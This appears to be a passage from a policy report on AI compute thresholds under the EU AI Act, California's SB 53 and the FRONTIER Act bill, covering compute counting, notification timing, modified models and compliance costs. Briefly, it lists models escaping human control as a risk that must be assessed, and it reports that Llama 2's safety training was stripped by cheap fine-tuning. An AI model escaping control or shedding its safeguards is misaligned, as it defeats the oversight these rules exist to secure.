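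GPT-4 crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so the same seven years would end in 2030. If this precedent holds, open-weight developers would by then be a large share of those above the EU's threshold, and universities almost none. But 10^25 will still be much harder for a small developer to afford than 10^23 was in 2024. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $190,000 at October's rental prices. If prices keep falling 30% a year, a run of 10^25 will take about 13 years to become that cheap. Until then, the small developers that cross the threshold will mostly be companies with millions of dollars from investors to spend on training.

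## Whether a developer can know in advance that it is covered

A developer planning a training run faces less uncertainty than the forecasters do. It knows how many chips it will rent and for how long, so if it expects to use 10^24 FLOP, it can be almost sure of staying below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Coverage is harder to predict for a developer that will end up close to a threshold or that builds on another company's model, because it can depend on which operations the developer has to count and on who the law regards as the model's developer.

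The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed rules on both points. The Commission published them on 18 July, about two weeks before the EU AI Act's duties for such models began. They do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

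### What a developer has to count

The general rule for the 10^25 threshold is that a developer counts all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes every operation that helps adjust the parameters, whether in pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also includes the computation used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model), unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100.

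Synthetic data can make up most of the total. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on a token takes about six. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters generates 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each and then trains on the best 10:

generation: 2 × 10^10 × 100,000 = 2 × 10^15 FLOP

training: 6 × 10^10 × 10,000 = 6 × 10^14 FLOP

The developer must report more than four times as much computation as it used for the training itself. If it published all 100 answers, it could apparently leave out the computation used to generate them. The Commission makes this exception because it may be impossible to tell public synthetic data from other public data.

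The difference is far greater in some kinds of reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues calculate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move, so counting only the training step would leave out more than 99% of the compute.

Developers can leave safety tests and other evaluations out of the compute count because they do not improve the model. They can also leave out the compute used to train a larger teacher model for distillation, or to train the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. Exploratory research that only teaches staff how to train better does not count, and neither do failed experiments in generating data. A full training run that the developer abandons probably does not count either, since it does not contribute to the final model, although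 the guidelines do not mention that case. If the developer restarts from a saved copy of the partly trained model, the operations that produced the copy contribute to the final model and so count.

California's SB 53 is much less specific. It includes later modifications to the model, but it does not mention the other items in the table.

| Computation | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | SB 53 |
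|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is public | Not stated |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | Does not count | Not stated |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Not stated |
| Evaluations | Does not count | Not stated |

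Suppose a lab uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate data for it. If the operations used to generate data count, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the lab is a frontier developer under California's law. If they don't count, the lab has no duties under that law. The lab cannot tell from the statute alone whether they count.

### Estimating the total before training

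The EU guidelines let a developer choose how to estimate its training compute. They describe the two usual methods, one based on chip use and the other on parameters and training tokens. An operation counts the same whatever its numerical precision. The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the figure it reports. The Commission also expects the developer to document its assumptions.

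A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold of 10^25. The guidelines do not exempt models that exceed the threshold by less than the margin of error, so if the developer later discovers the true figure, it must notify the Commission. To be confident of staying below the threshold, it would have to keep its estimate under about 7.7 × 10^24, giving up almost a quarter of the compute it could otherwise use.

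The two methods can also disagree by more than 30%. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models and found that their results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer that calculates 8 × 10^24 FLOP from its model's parameters and training tokens might get 1.1 × 10^25 from its chip records, so the choice of method could decide whether the law covers it.

Before training starts, the method based on parameters and tokens is usually more dependable than the chip method, because the developer chooses both numbers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives a result only about 6% lower than a more detailed calculation. The chip method requires the developer to guess what share of the chips' peak speed training will reach, which typically ranges from 20% to 60% for language models. Neither method helps much with reinforcement learning if the developer plans to continue until the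 model stops improving and does not know how long that will take.

### When the EU duty to notify begins

The AI Act's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can depend on when a provider learns that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP. According to the guidelines, a provider should estimate its compute before it starts the main pretraining run, because it has to reserve the chips by then. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then, before the model exists. If it is below, the provider must track its compute during training and any later development of the model.

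A developer can estimate its training compute more reliably as training approaches. Erben and colleagues suggest that it has only a rough idea of the model's size three to twelve months before training, and a much better one after small test runs two to six weeks before. They consider the best time for notification to be when the developer commits its chips, a few days to two weeks before training, because the estimate is then reliable and the developer has not yet used most of the compute. A startup planning a run close to the threshold might therefore have only a few weeks between a firm estimate and the start of training.

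The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. Providers submit the notification through a confidential online platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

A provider can argue in its notification that the model will not match the most advanced ones, for instance by forecasting its test scores. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability, so as the most advanced models improve, this argument should become easier to make for a model just above 10^25 FLOP. But a startup planning a training run cannot rely on the Commission accepting it. The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument, and the guidelines set no deadline for a decision.

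### Building on another developer's model

Many small firms adapt an existing model instead of training their own. In the EU, a firm that does this becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats it as a sign of significant change if the firm uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it. If the firm becomes a provider and the original model was in the systemic-risk category, the modified model is too, and the firm must notify the Commission.

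Suppose a small firm downloads an open-weight model with 300 billion parameters, which took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The firm can use up to 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $19 million at October's rental prices, before it becomes a provider. If it trains the model on 200 billion tokens of medical text, it uses

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^11) = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about 1% of the original training compute and costs roughly $700,000. The firm would need about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach one third.

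A different limit applies if the firm does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. For a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of the 10^23 indicative figure, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. In this example, the firm's limit falls by two thirds, and the cost of reaching it falls to about $6.3 million. Spending $10 million on reinforcement learning, which would use about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would make the firm a provider if the original compute was unknown, but not if the original developer had published the figure. Open-weight developers can therefore give their users more legal certainty by publishing the number of training tokens. Users can then estimate the training compute, since they already know the number of parameters from the downloaded model.

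How the rule applies depends on who does the extra training. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If its own developer adds 2 × 10^24, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the model enters the systemic-risk category. If another firm adds the same amount, that firm does not normally become a provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute. The original developer's model remains at 9 × 10^24, so nobody would have systemic-risk duties for the modified model unless the Commission intervened.

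A firm can also become a provider without training anything. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market in its distribution terms, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. A startup therefore needs to check the terms of any model it uses as well as its own training compute.

The guidelines don't estimate how many modifiers the one-third rule would catch. They state that "currently few modifications may meet the criterion" and that the number may grow as firms use more compute to modify models. The available figures support this. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 1% as much compute to fine-tune its largest Llama 3 model as it had used to pretrain it. They also cite an estimate that training after pretraining made up about 20% of the total training compute for DeepSeek's R1. That equals a quarter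 of the pretraining compute, which is less than the one-third threshold, so another firm could have used the same amount to modify the model without becoming a provider.

The Commission does not appear to have revised these rules. Its page for providers still listed the July 2025 guidelines in April 2026, and *EU AI Act News* (2026), a late-July briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the same 10^23 test for general-purpose models. The briefing dates the guidelines to 2026, probably by mistake, since it describes the content of the 2025 version.

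SB 53 has no one-third rule. It counts the original training run toward a modified model's compute, but a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations themselves. So the small firm in the example would seem to be exempt in California, even if the original model was far above the threshold.

### Crossing a threshold after the plan is made

A developer that planned to stay below a threshold can cross it by training the same model further. Under the EU guidelines, everything the original developer does to a model after the main pretraining run counts as part of the same model, even after release. If the developer spends 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and 1% as much on later training, the total is about 8.6 × 10^24. If later training makes up a fifth of the total, as in DeepSeek's R1, the total is about 1.06 × 10^25, which is over the EU's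 threshold. The developer controls how much further training it does, and can foresee crossing the threshold if it keeps a running total from the start.

A change in the counting rules can come with much less warning. In its consultation draft of April 2025, the Commission proposed an indicative figure of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models that generate text or images, according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm. It raised the figure to 10^23 in the final version, after concluding that several small models it had used as examples were academic or non-profit research models and not representative of the models the Act should cover. A company with a text model at 3 × 10^22 FLOP therefore learned only 15 days before the duties began that it would probably be exempt.

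That change helped small developers, but a future one might not. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines whenever it finds this necessary, and they set no minimum notice period. Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft with the final version, expects the guidelines to change further as technology does. Erben and colleagues warn that a developer using a training technique outside the current definition may have to reconsider whether to release its model if the definition changes between the start of training and release.

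Changing the threshold itself takes longer. Under the Commission's procedure, developers usually get three to six months' notice after it adopts a change. If a new California law followed SB 53's timetable, they would get about three months after it was signed. Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical training run takes two to six months, so a developer could start training under one threshold and finish under another.

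A lower threshold could also cover models that a developer had already trained. SB 53 applies to anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. If AB 1 cut the threshold to 10^25 FLOP and kept that wording, a lab that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could become a frontier developer in January 2028 without training anything new. By then it would have known about the bill for a year, but it could no longer change how much compute it had used to train the model.

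### When several parties pool their computers

Universities, startups and volunteers can train a model together by linking computers in different places. Dean Ball's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) points out that most universities have a few hundred AI chips at best. Training with 10^25 FLOP on 300 H100s, at 40% of peak speed, would take more than two and a half years. Twenty universities with 300 each could do it in about seven weeks if linking their chips didn't slow training. In practice it would, because the sites have to keep exchanging parameter updates over much slower connections than those inside a data centre.

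Pooled runs have been far smaller than that. The largest run that organisers had documented by early 2026 appears to be the one that trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. Participants, who needed no approval to join, trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The usual rule puts its training compute at about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the EU's indicative figure for general-purpose models but only about a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold.

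Spreading a training run over many sites makes the responsible developer harder to identify, though it does not reduce the run's training compute. Under the EU guidelines, if a consortium has a model developed and puts it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case. A university that organises the project and publishes the model would therefore probably be the provider, while one that lends its chips for a month normally would not. The coordinator can still calculate the total training compute from the model's parameters and training tokens, even if it knows little about the participants' chips.

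The guidelines are less helpful for a project without a clear coordinator, where anyone can join and several groups may publish the result. In California, coverage under SB 53 depends on how much computing power a person has used. If 20 universities contribute equally to a run just above 10^26 operations, each uses only about 5 × 10^24, and the law does not specify whether to add their shares together. Illinois law is somewhat clearer. Its list of possible developers includes partnerships and other non-governmental organisations, so a formal consortium could be a single developer.

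Ball's main worry is that a developer could split a run among several data centres to hide its size. Regulators would find this hard to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that existing threshold rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. A dishonest consortium may therefore escape notice, but one that wants to comply still has to work out who should report.

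### Proposals for clearer rules

Erben and colleagues propose a shorter test, under which a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's self-play would count, because its games reflected what the model could do at that moment. Generating a reusable set of synthetic data would not, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the things to include. The Commission took the broader approach and counts this computation unless the data is public.

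Erben and colleagues also disagree with the Commission's eventual rule on models that a developer assembles from existing ones. Suppose a startup combines ten open models, each trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, into one model that sends each token through only some of them. The Commission would add up their compute, get 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and presume that the combined model poses systemic risk. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest amount used for any one of the ten, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because the combination mostly reuses abilities that its parts already had. Their rule would protect startups that build cheaply on other people's work, but they admit that a developer could use it to hide training compute by dividing it among several models.

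One proposal for reducing errors is to have developers report estimates from both usual methods and compare the geometric mean with the threshold. If a developer's estimates were 8 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the mean would be about 9.4 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The proposal would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for it. This would save a small team some record-keeping, but it could make the team less certain whether a model within 20% of the threshold is covered.

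Their most useful proposal for developers planning ahead is that the regulator publish its expected range for future thresholds at each twice-yearly review. The forecasts would not bind the regulator, but a startup preparing a training run for the following spring would at least know which way the threshold was likely to move.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*, reports that other researchers working for the Commission, looking for a better way to decide when a modified model counts as new, propose testing its behaviour. Such tests could catch a small modification that makes a model much more dangerous, which the one-third rule would miss. But a firm could run these tests only on the finished model, whereas it can apply the one-third rule before it spends anything.

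Cloud companies could warn developers that are approaching a regulatory threshold. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Egan and Heim intended this for monitoring customers, but it would also help a startup that had lost track of its total. It would not work for a developer that used several cloud companies or its own chips, unless someone combined the records.

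An advance ruling would give a developer more certainty than any of these. Tax authorities in many countries issue such rulings to tell taxpayers how the law will treat a specific transaction before they carry it out. An AI developer could describe its planned run and ask whether it had to count the synthetic data, or which member of a consortium was the provider. The regulator would have to answer within weeks for the ruling to be useful, because developers settle many details shortly before training. Neither the EU guidelines nor SB 53 provides for such binding answers. The EU's AI Office instead encourages developers to contact it informally during training, and Mayer Brown also points them to the AI Act Service Desk and to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

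A grace period would help a developer that crossed a threshold unexpectedly. In the first year of the EU's rules, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models, and it promised particular consideration for those preparing their first systemic-risk model when the duties began. That grace period ended on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These concessions were tied to fixed dates, so they mostly helped companies that were already near the frontier in 2025. A startup that first crosses 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will have no grace period, and its systemic-risk duties will apply as soon as its model crosses the threshold.

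## What coverage would cost a small or open-weight developer

The cost of coverage depends mostly on which law applies. A small developer that crosses the American threshold of 10^26 operations mainly has to write reports, while one that crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 has to run a safety programme with risk tests, outside evaluators and protection against hackers.

### What each law requires

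Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out the systemic-risk duties in four short points. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can choose to sign, gives the details. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, so a firm without its own compliance team has good reason to use the code.

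Suppose a startup that has signed the code works out on 1 March that its next training run will take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. Within four weeks of notifying, it must adopt a safety framework that sets out the levels of risk it would accept, the precautions it would take at each level and who is responsible for them. It runs light tests at points it has chosen in advance, for instance after a certain amount of training.

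Before release, the startup must assess at least four risks: that the model could escape human control, manipulate people on a large scale, enable large cyberattacks, or help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The evaluators need a relevant doctorate, three years' experience or something equivalent. They also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The startup then sends the EU's AI Office a report with the results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

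Until it publishes or deletes the model's parameters, the startup must also protect them from theft. It has to plan for attackers including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the startup has two days to report major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

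Under SB 53, a startup with revenue below $500 million needs no safety framework, outside evaluator or yearly review, only transparency and incident reports.

The bottom tier of the FRONTIER Act is similar, with one addition for open-weight developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' text lists the release of a model's weights (its parameters) as an example of a "substantial modification", which would require a separate transparency report. A developer that sold access to its model and published the weights six months later would probably have to report twice. Developers in the higher tiers would get 90 days to prepare after first qualifying.

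The table leaves out incident reports, which every tier must make.

| Law and tier | When first covered | Yearly or more often | For each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models, under the code | Adopt a safety framework | Review the framework yearly; update reports on the most capable models every six months; monitor models in use | Notification, risk assessment, internal and outside evaluations, model report |
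| SB 53, revenue up to $500 million | Nothing further | Nothing further | Short transparency report |
| SB 53, revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework | Review the framework yearly; send regular summaries of risks from internal use | Transparency report with risk assessments |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), bottom tier | Nothing further | Nothing further | Transparency report, and another for a substantial modification |
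| FRONTIER Act (bill), large | Publish a framework, register, hire an auditor | Independent audit, framework review and renewed registration yearly; risk summaries every three months | Transparency report with risk assessments |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large | Also hire a licensed verifier | Also a verifier's report at least every six months | Same as for large developers |

The federal audit would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $333 million a year on average. Even if an audit cost $1 million, that would be only 0.3% of the yearly average. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. A large, privately held developer would also have to tell the government who owns 5% or more of it.

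### What compliance might cost

The Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act does not estimate the cost of the systemic-risk duties. The Act had no rules for general-purpose models when the Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council added those rules during negotiations.

A supporting study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated the cost of the quality management system that makers of high-risk AI products must have, which is comparable to the code's safety framework. It put the cost at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a system and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation warned that a small firm with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000, which is roughly the top of that range plus a year's maintenance. CEPS replied that the figure applied only to firms that had no such system already.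 Both sides had an interest in the answer, since technology companies help fund the think tank that the Center belongs to, and the Commission, which had written the law, paid for the CEPS study. Even €400,000 would be only 2% to 3% of the $19 million computing bill for a run of 10^25 FLOP at October's prices, but a quality management system does not include biological or cyber testing.

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule to carry out President Biden's executive order. It estimated that companies would spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year on reporting alone, and that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. If all 15 reported, each would spend about 333 hours a year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is about $67,000, or less than 0.04% of the $190 million bill for a training run of 10^26 operations. The proposed reports were quarterly and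 more detailed than SB 53's transparency report, so a small developer in California would probably spend no more than this unless it had an incident.

Appenzeller and Perault argue that complex rules would make startups divert money from their products to lawyers and accounting firms, but they don't estimate how much. California's fiscal committees look mainly at what a bill would cost the state.

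The code gives enough detail to estimate roughly what complying with the EU's rules would cost a developer. Suppose a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, and works 220 days. Suppose also three people need 20 days to evaluate each of the four risks.

| Work in the first year | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own evaluations | 4 risks × 3 people × 20 days | $327,000 |
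| Outside evaluations | Same time and pay | $327,000 |
| Framework, reports and monitoring | 2 people full-time | $600,000 |
| Security | 2 people full-time | $600,000 |
| Total | | About $1.85 million |

The total cost is about 10% of the computing bill for a run of 10^25 FLOP. It would be 1.9% of the yearly budget of a startup that spends $100 million on research, and 3.7% of the budget of a $50 million non-profit. The staffing figures are the least certain. A company that sells access to its models would employ security engineers anyway, while one that starts with no safety staff might need more than four people. The total also excludes legal advice and computing for tests.

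Nearly all of this cost is labour, which does not get cheaper when chips do. Once falling prices reduce the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run to $3.2 million, compliance at today's wages would equal 58% of the cost of the computing. A startup with a budget of $10 million a year could afford such a run, but compliance would take almost a fifth of that budget. The burden is therefore likely to be heaviest for developers that have not yet crossed the EU's threshold.

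Ignoring the duties could cost more than complying. The EU can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with €30 million in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be half that turnover.

### Relief for small firms

The code lets small and medium-sized firms put less detail in their model reports. These firms can make one board member responsible for overseeing systemic risk, instead of the committee a larger company would normally set up. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations and with monitoring after release, although the code says only that the office "may provide support or resources".

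Some heavily funded labs could qualify as small or medium-sized firms. The EU generally defines these as firms with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A lab with 100 staff, €1 billion from investors and few sales would qualify, unless a large company owned enough of it to change the calculation. The code extends its relief to "small mid-caps", a category that covers firms with fewer than 750 staff and has somewhat higher financial limits.

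This relief mostly reduces paperwork. A small firm must still test its model to the same scientific standard as Google, and testing accounts for much of the cost. Two provisions that apply to firms of any size could save a small firm more money than this relief does.

The first exempts a model from the code's security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. An attacker would gain little by stealing such a model. Many small developers train models weaker than the best open-weight ones, so they would not have to spend the $600,000 on security included in the calculation above.

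The second provision covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already on the market. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor differences, and the developer must have no reason to expect greater risk from it. The model then needs no outside evaluation, six-monthly update or published summary. With both provisions, the first-year cost falls to about $930,000, or 5% of the computing bill.

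A first-time developer may struggle to use the second provision, because it must know enough about the reference model to carry out a full risk assessment of it. Large companies can use their own earlier models, but a startup would need somebody else's. Being able to download that model's parameters might not be enough if its developer had kept the training data and safety methods secret. Developers that publish everything about their models could help smaller firms, provided the models were capable enough to serve as a reference.

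If a developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and finds none, it can release its model without them. It must still allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Public bodies offer some help with testing. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, and the EU's "AI factories" give startups access to public supercomputers. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53 sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud for AI research. Building it depends on future funding. None of these programmes supplies the biologists and security experts who make evaluations expensive.

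### What is different about open-weight models

The AI Act exempts developers of only some open-source models from its documentation duties, and the exemption does not cover models classified as posing systemic risk. To qualify under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. A qualifying developer outside the EU does not need a representative there unless its model enters the systemic-risk category.

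Many models that people call open do not qualify for the open-source exemption. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences that restrict companies with very large numbers of users, as Meta's Llama licence does. Developers who release models under such licences do not get the exemption even below 10^25 FLOP.

Publishing a model's parameters makes some of the code's duties easier to meet. The developer no longer has to protect the parameters from theft, and outside researchers can test the model without asking for access. Under the code, a public download counts as one way of giving evaluators the access they need.

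Other duties are harder to meet but still possible. An open-weight developer cannot see what people ask a model that runs on their own computers, so it cannot search usage logs for signs of an attack. But the code lists logs as just one example of monitoring, along with user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware. The deadlines for reporting an incident start when the developer learns that its model was involved, and it has to explain the cause only to the best of its knowledge.

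The safeguards themselves are a bigger problem, because the code requires them to withstand attempts at removal, including by fine-tuning. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A developer that publishes a model's parameters therefore has to show that the model would be acceptably safe even if it didn't refuse dangerous requests.

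One way to do this is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In 2025 the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, though they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute, so a small lab could afford it.

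If a developer finds a model's risks unacceptable, the code requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", but nobody can recall parameters that people have already downloaded. The same problem would arise if an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act required a developer to stop everyone else from using a model, though the developer could comply with an order to stop distributing it. The maximum penalty for violating an emergency order would be $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

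Supporters of regulation argue for stricter checks before release because an open-weight developer cannot recall a model's parameters after publishing them. The code offers an intermediate step, in which the developer gives vetted users access before publishing the parameters.

Open-weight developers can reply that a duty nobody can meet amounts to a ban. If the Commission read the code as requiring developers to be able to recall their models, no systemic-risk model could be open. The code doesn't have to be read that way, since it requires recall only as necessary and safeguards that take account of how the developer releases the model. A sensible regulator would ask for thorough tests before release and realistic steps afterwards, such as warning users and withdrawing the download. But most of the cost would then come before release, when a small developer has just paid for training and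 has earned nothing from the model.

### Three developers outside the largest companies

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the best-known European developer of open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that its Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twice the EU's threshold. Mistral published the parameters under a licence for research and non-commercial use, so the model would not have qualified for the open-source exemption even below the threshold. Because the model was on the market before August 2025, Mistral has until August 2027 to make it comply with the EU's rules.

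Its successor shows how a larger model can be harder to classify. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for each token. Pretraining would pass the threshold only if it used more than about 41 trillion tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.1 × 10^10) ≈ 4.1 × 10^13

Mistral did not give the number of tokens when it released the model, so outsiders can't tell from these figures which duties apply.

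Mistral opposed the rules before accepting them. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company, said in 2023 that the AI Act could kill Mistral. In early July 2025 Mistral joined more than 40 European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. About a week later it announced that it would sign the code. It raised €1.7 billion that September, so it could easily pay the costs estimated above. It probably no longer qualifies for the code's relief for small firms.

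The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a non-profit lab in Seattle that publishes its models' parameters, training data and code. It argues that researchers need all three to understand how a model works. Its largest Olmo 3 model, from November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, its training compute was about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a ninth of the EU's threshold and about a ninetieth of California's.

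Ai2 would therefore need to use nine times as much compute before the EU's systemic-risk duties applied to it. In 2025 it won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for a five-year project to build open models, or about $30 million a year. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would use almost two thirds of a year's funding, and compliance about 6% more. At today's prices, the cost of compute is a much greater obstacle for Ai2 than the law.

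Swiss public institutions have come closer to the threshold. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its parameters, data and methods. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The developers published a training-data summary and other documents for the AI Act, which shows that a public project can handle the lighter duties for general-purpose models. A successor trained with 60% more compute would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and its developers would also have to arrange risk evaluations, outside testing and incident reporting. Universities have less experience with these than with documentation.

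Non-profits and universities might also argue that the Act does not apply to them, because it covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Under EU guidance on product law, however, a non-profit can carry on commercial activity, and whether it does is decided case by case, taking account of how regularly it supplies the product. A non-profit lab that released a new model every few months could not safely assume that it was exempt.

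### How developers have responded

Mistral's signature suggests that the code is tolerable for a well-funded company. It is weaker evidence of what following the code costs, because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Large American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed in 2025. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. It still has the same duties, but has to show in its own way that it complies.

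Meta has also kept models out of Europe. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment, and the licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images excludes companies and individuals based in the EU. This is poor evidence that a compute threshold leads developers to withhold models, because the dispute at the time was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training, and the smaller of the Llama 3.2 models excluded has only 11 billion parameters.

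A developer whose model falls below a threshold was not necessarily avoiding the law. Better algorithms can explain why most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Apertus was trained with 63% of the compute that the EU's threshold specifies, which could equally reflect how much time the project had on a public supercomputer.

Economists can detect avoidance by looking for clusters just below a legal threshold. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, unusually many firms have 49. The same test could eventually work for AI models if developers published their training compute. Outside estimates are off by a factor of two on average, so a cluster at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would look like an ordinary spread of models on both sides of the threshold.
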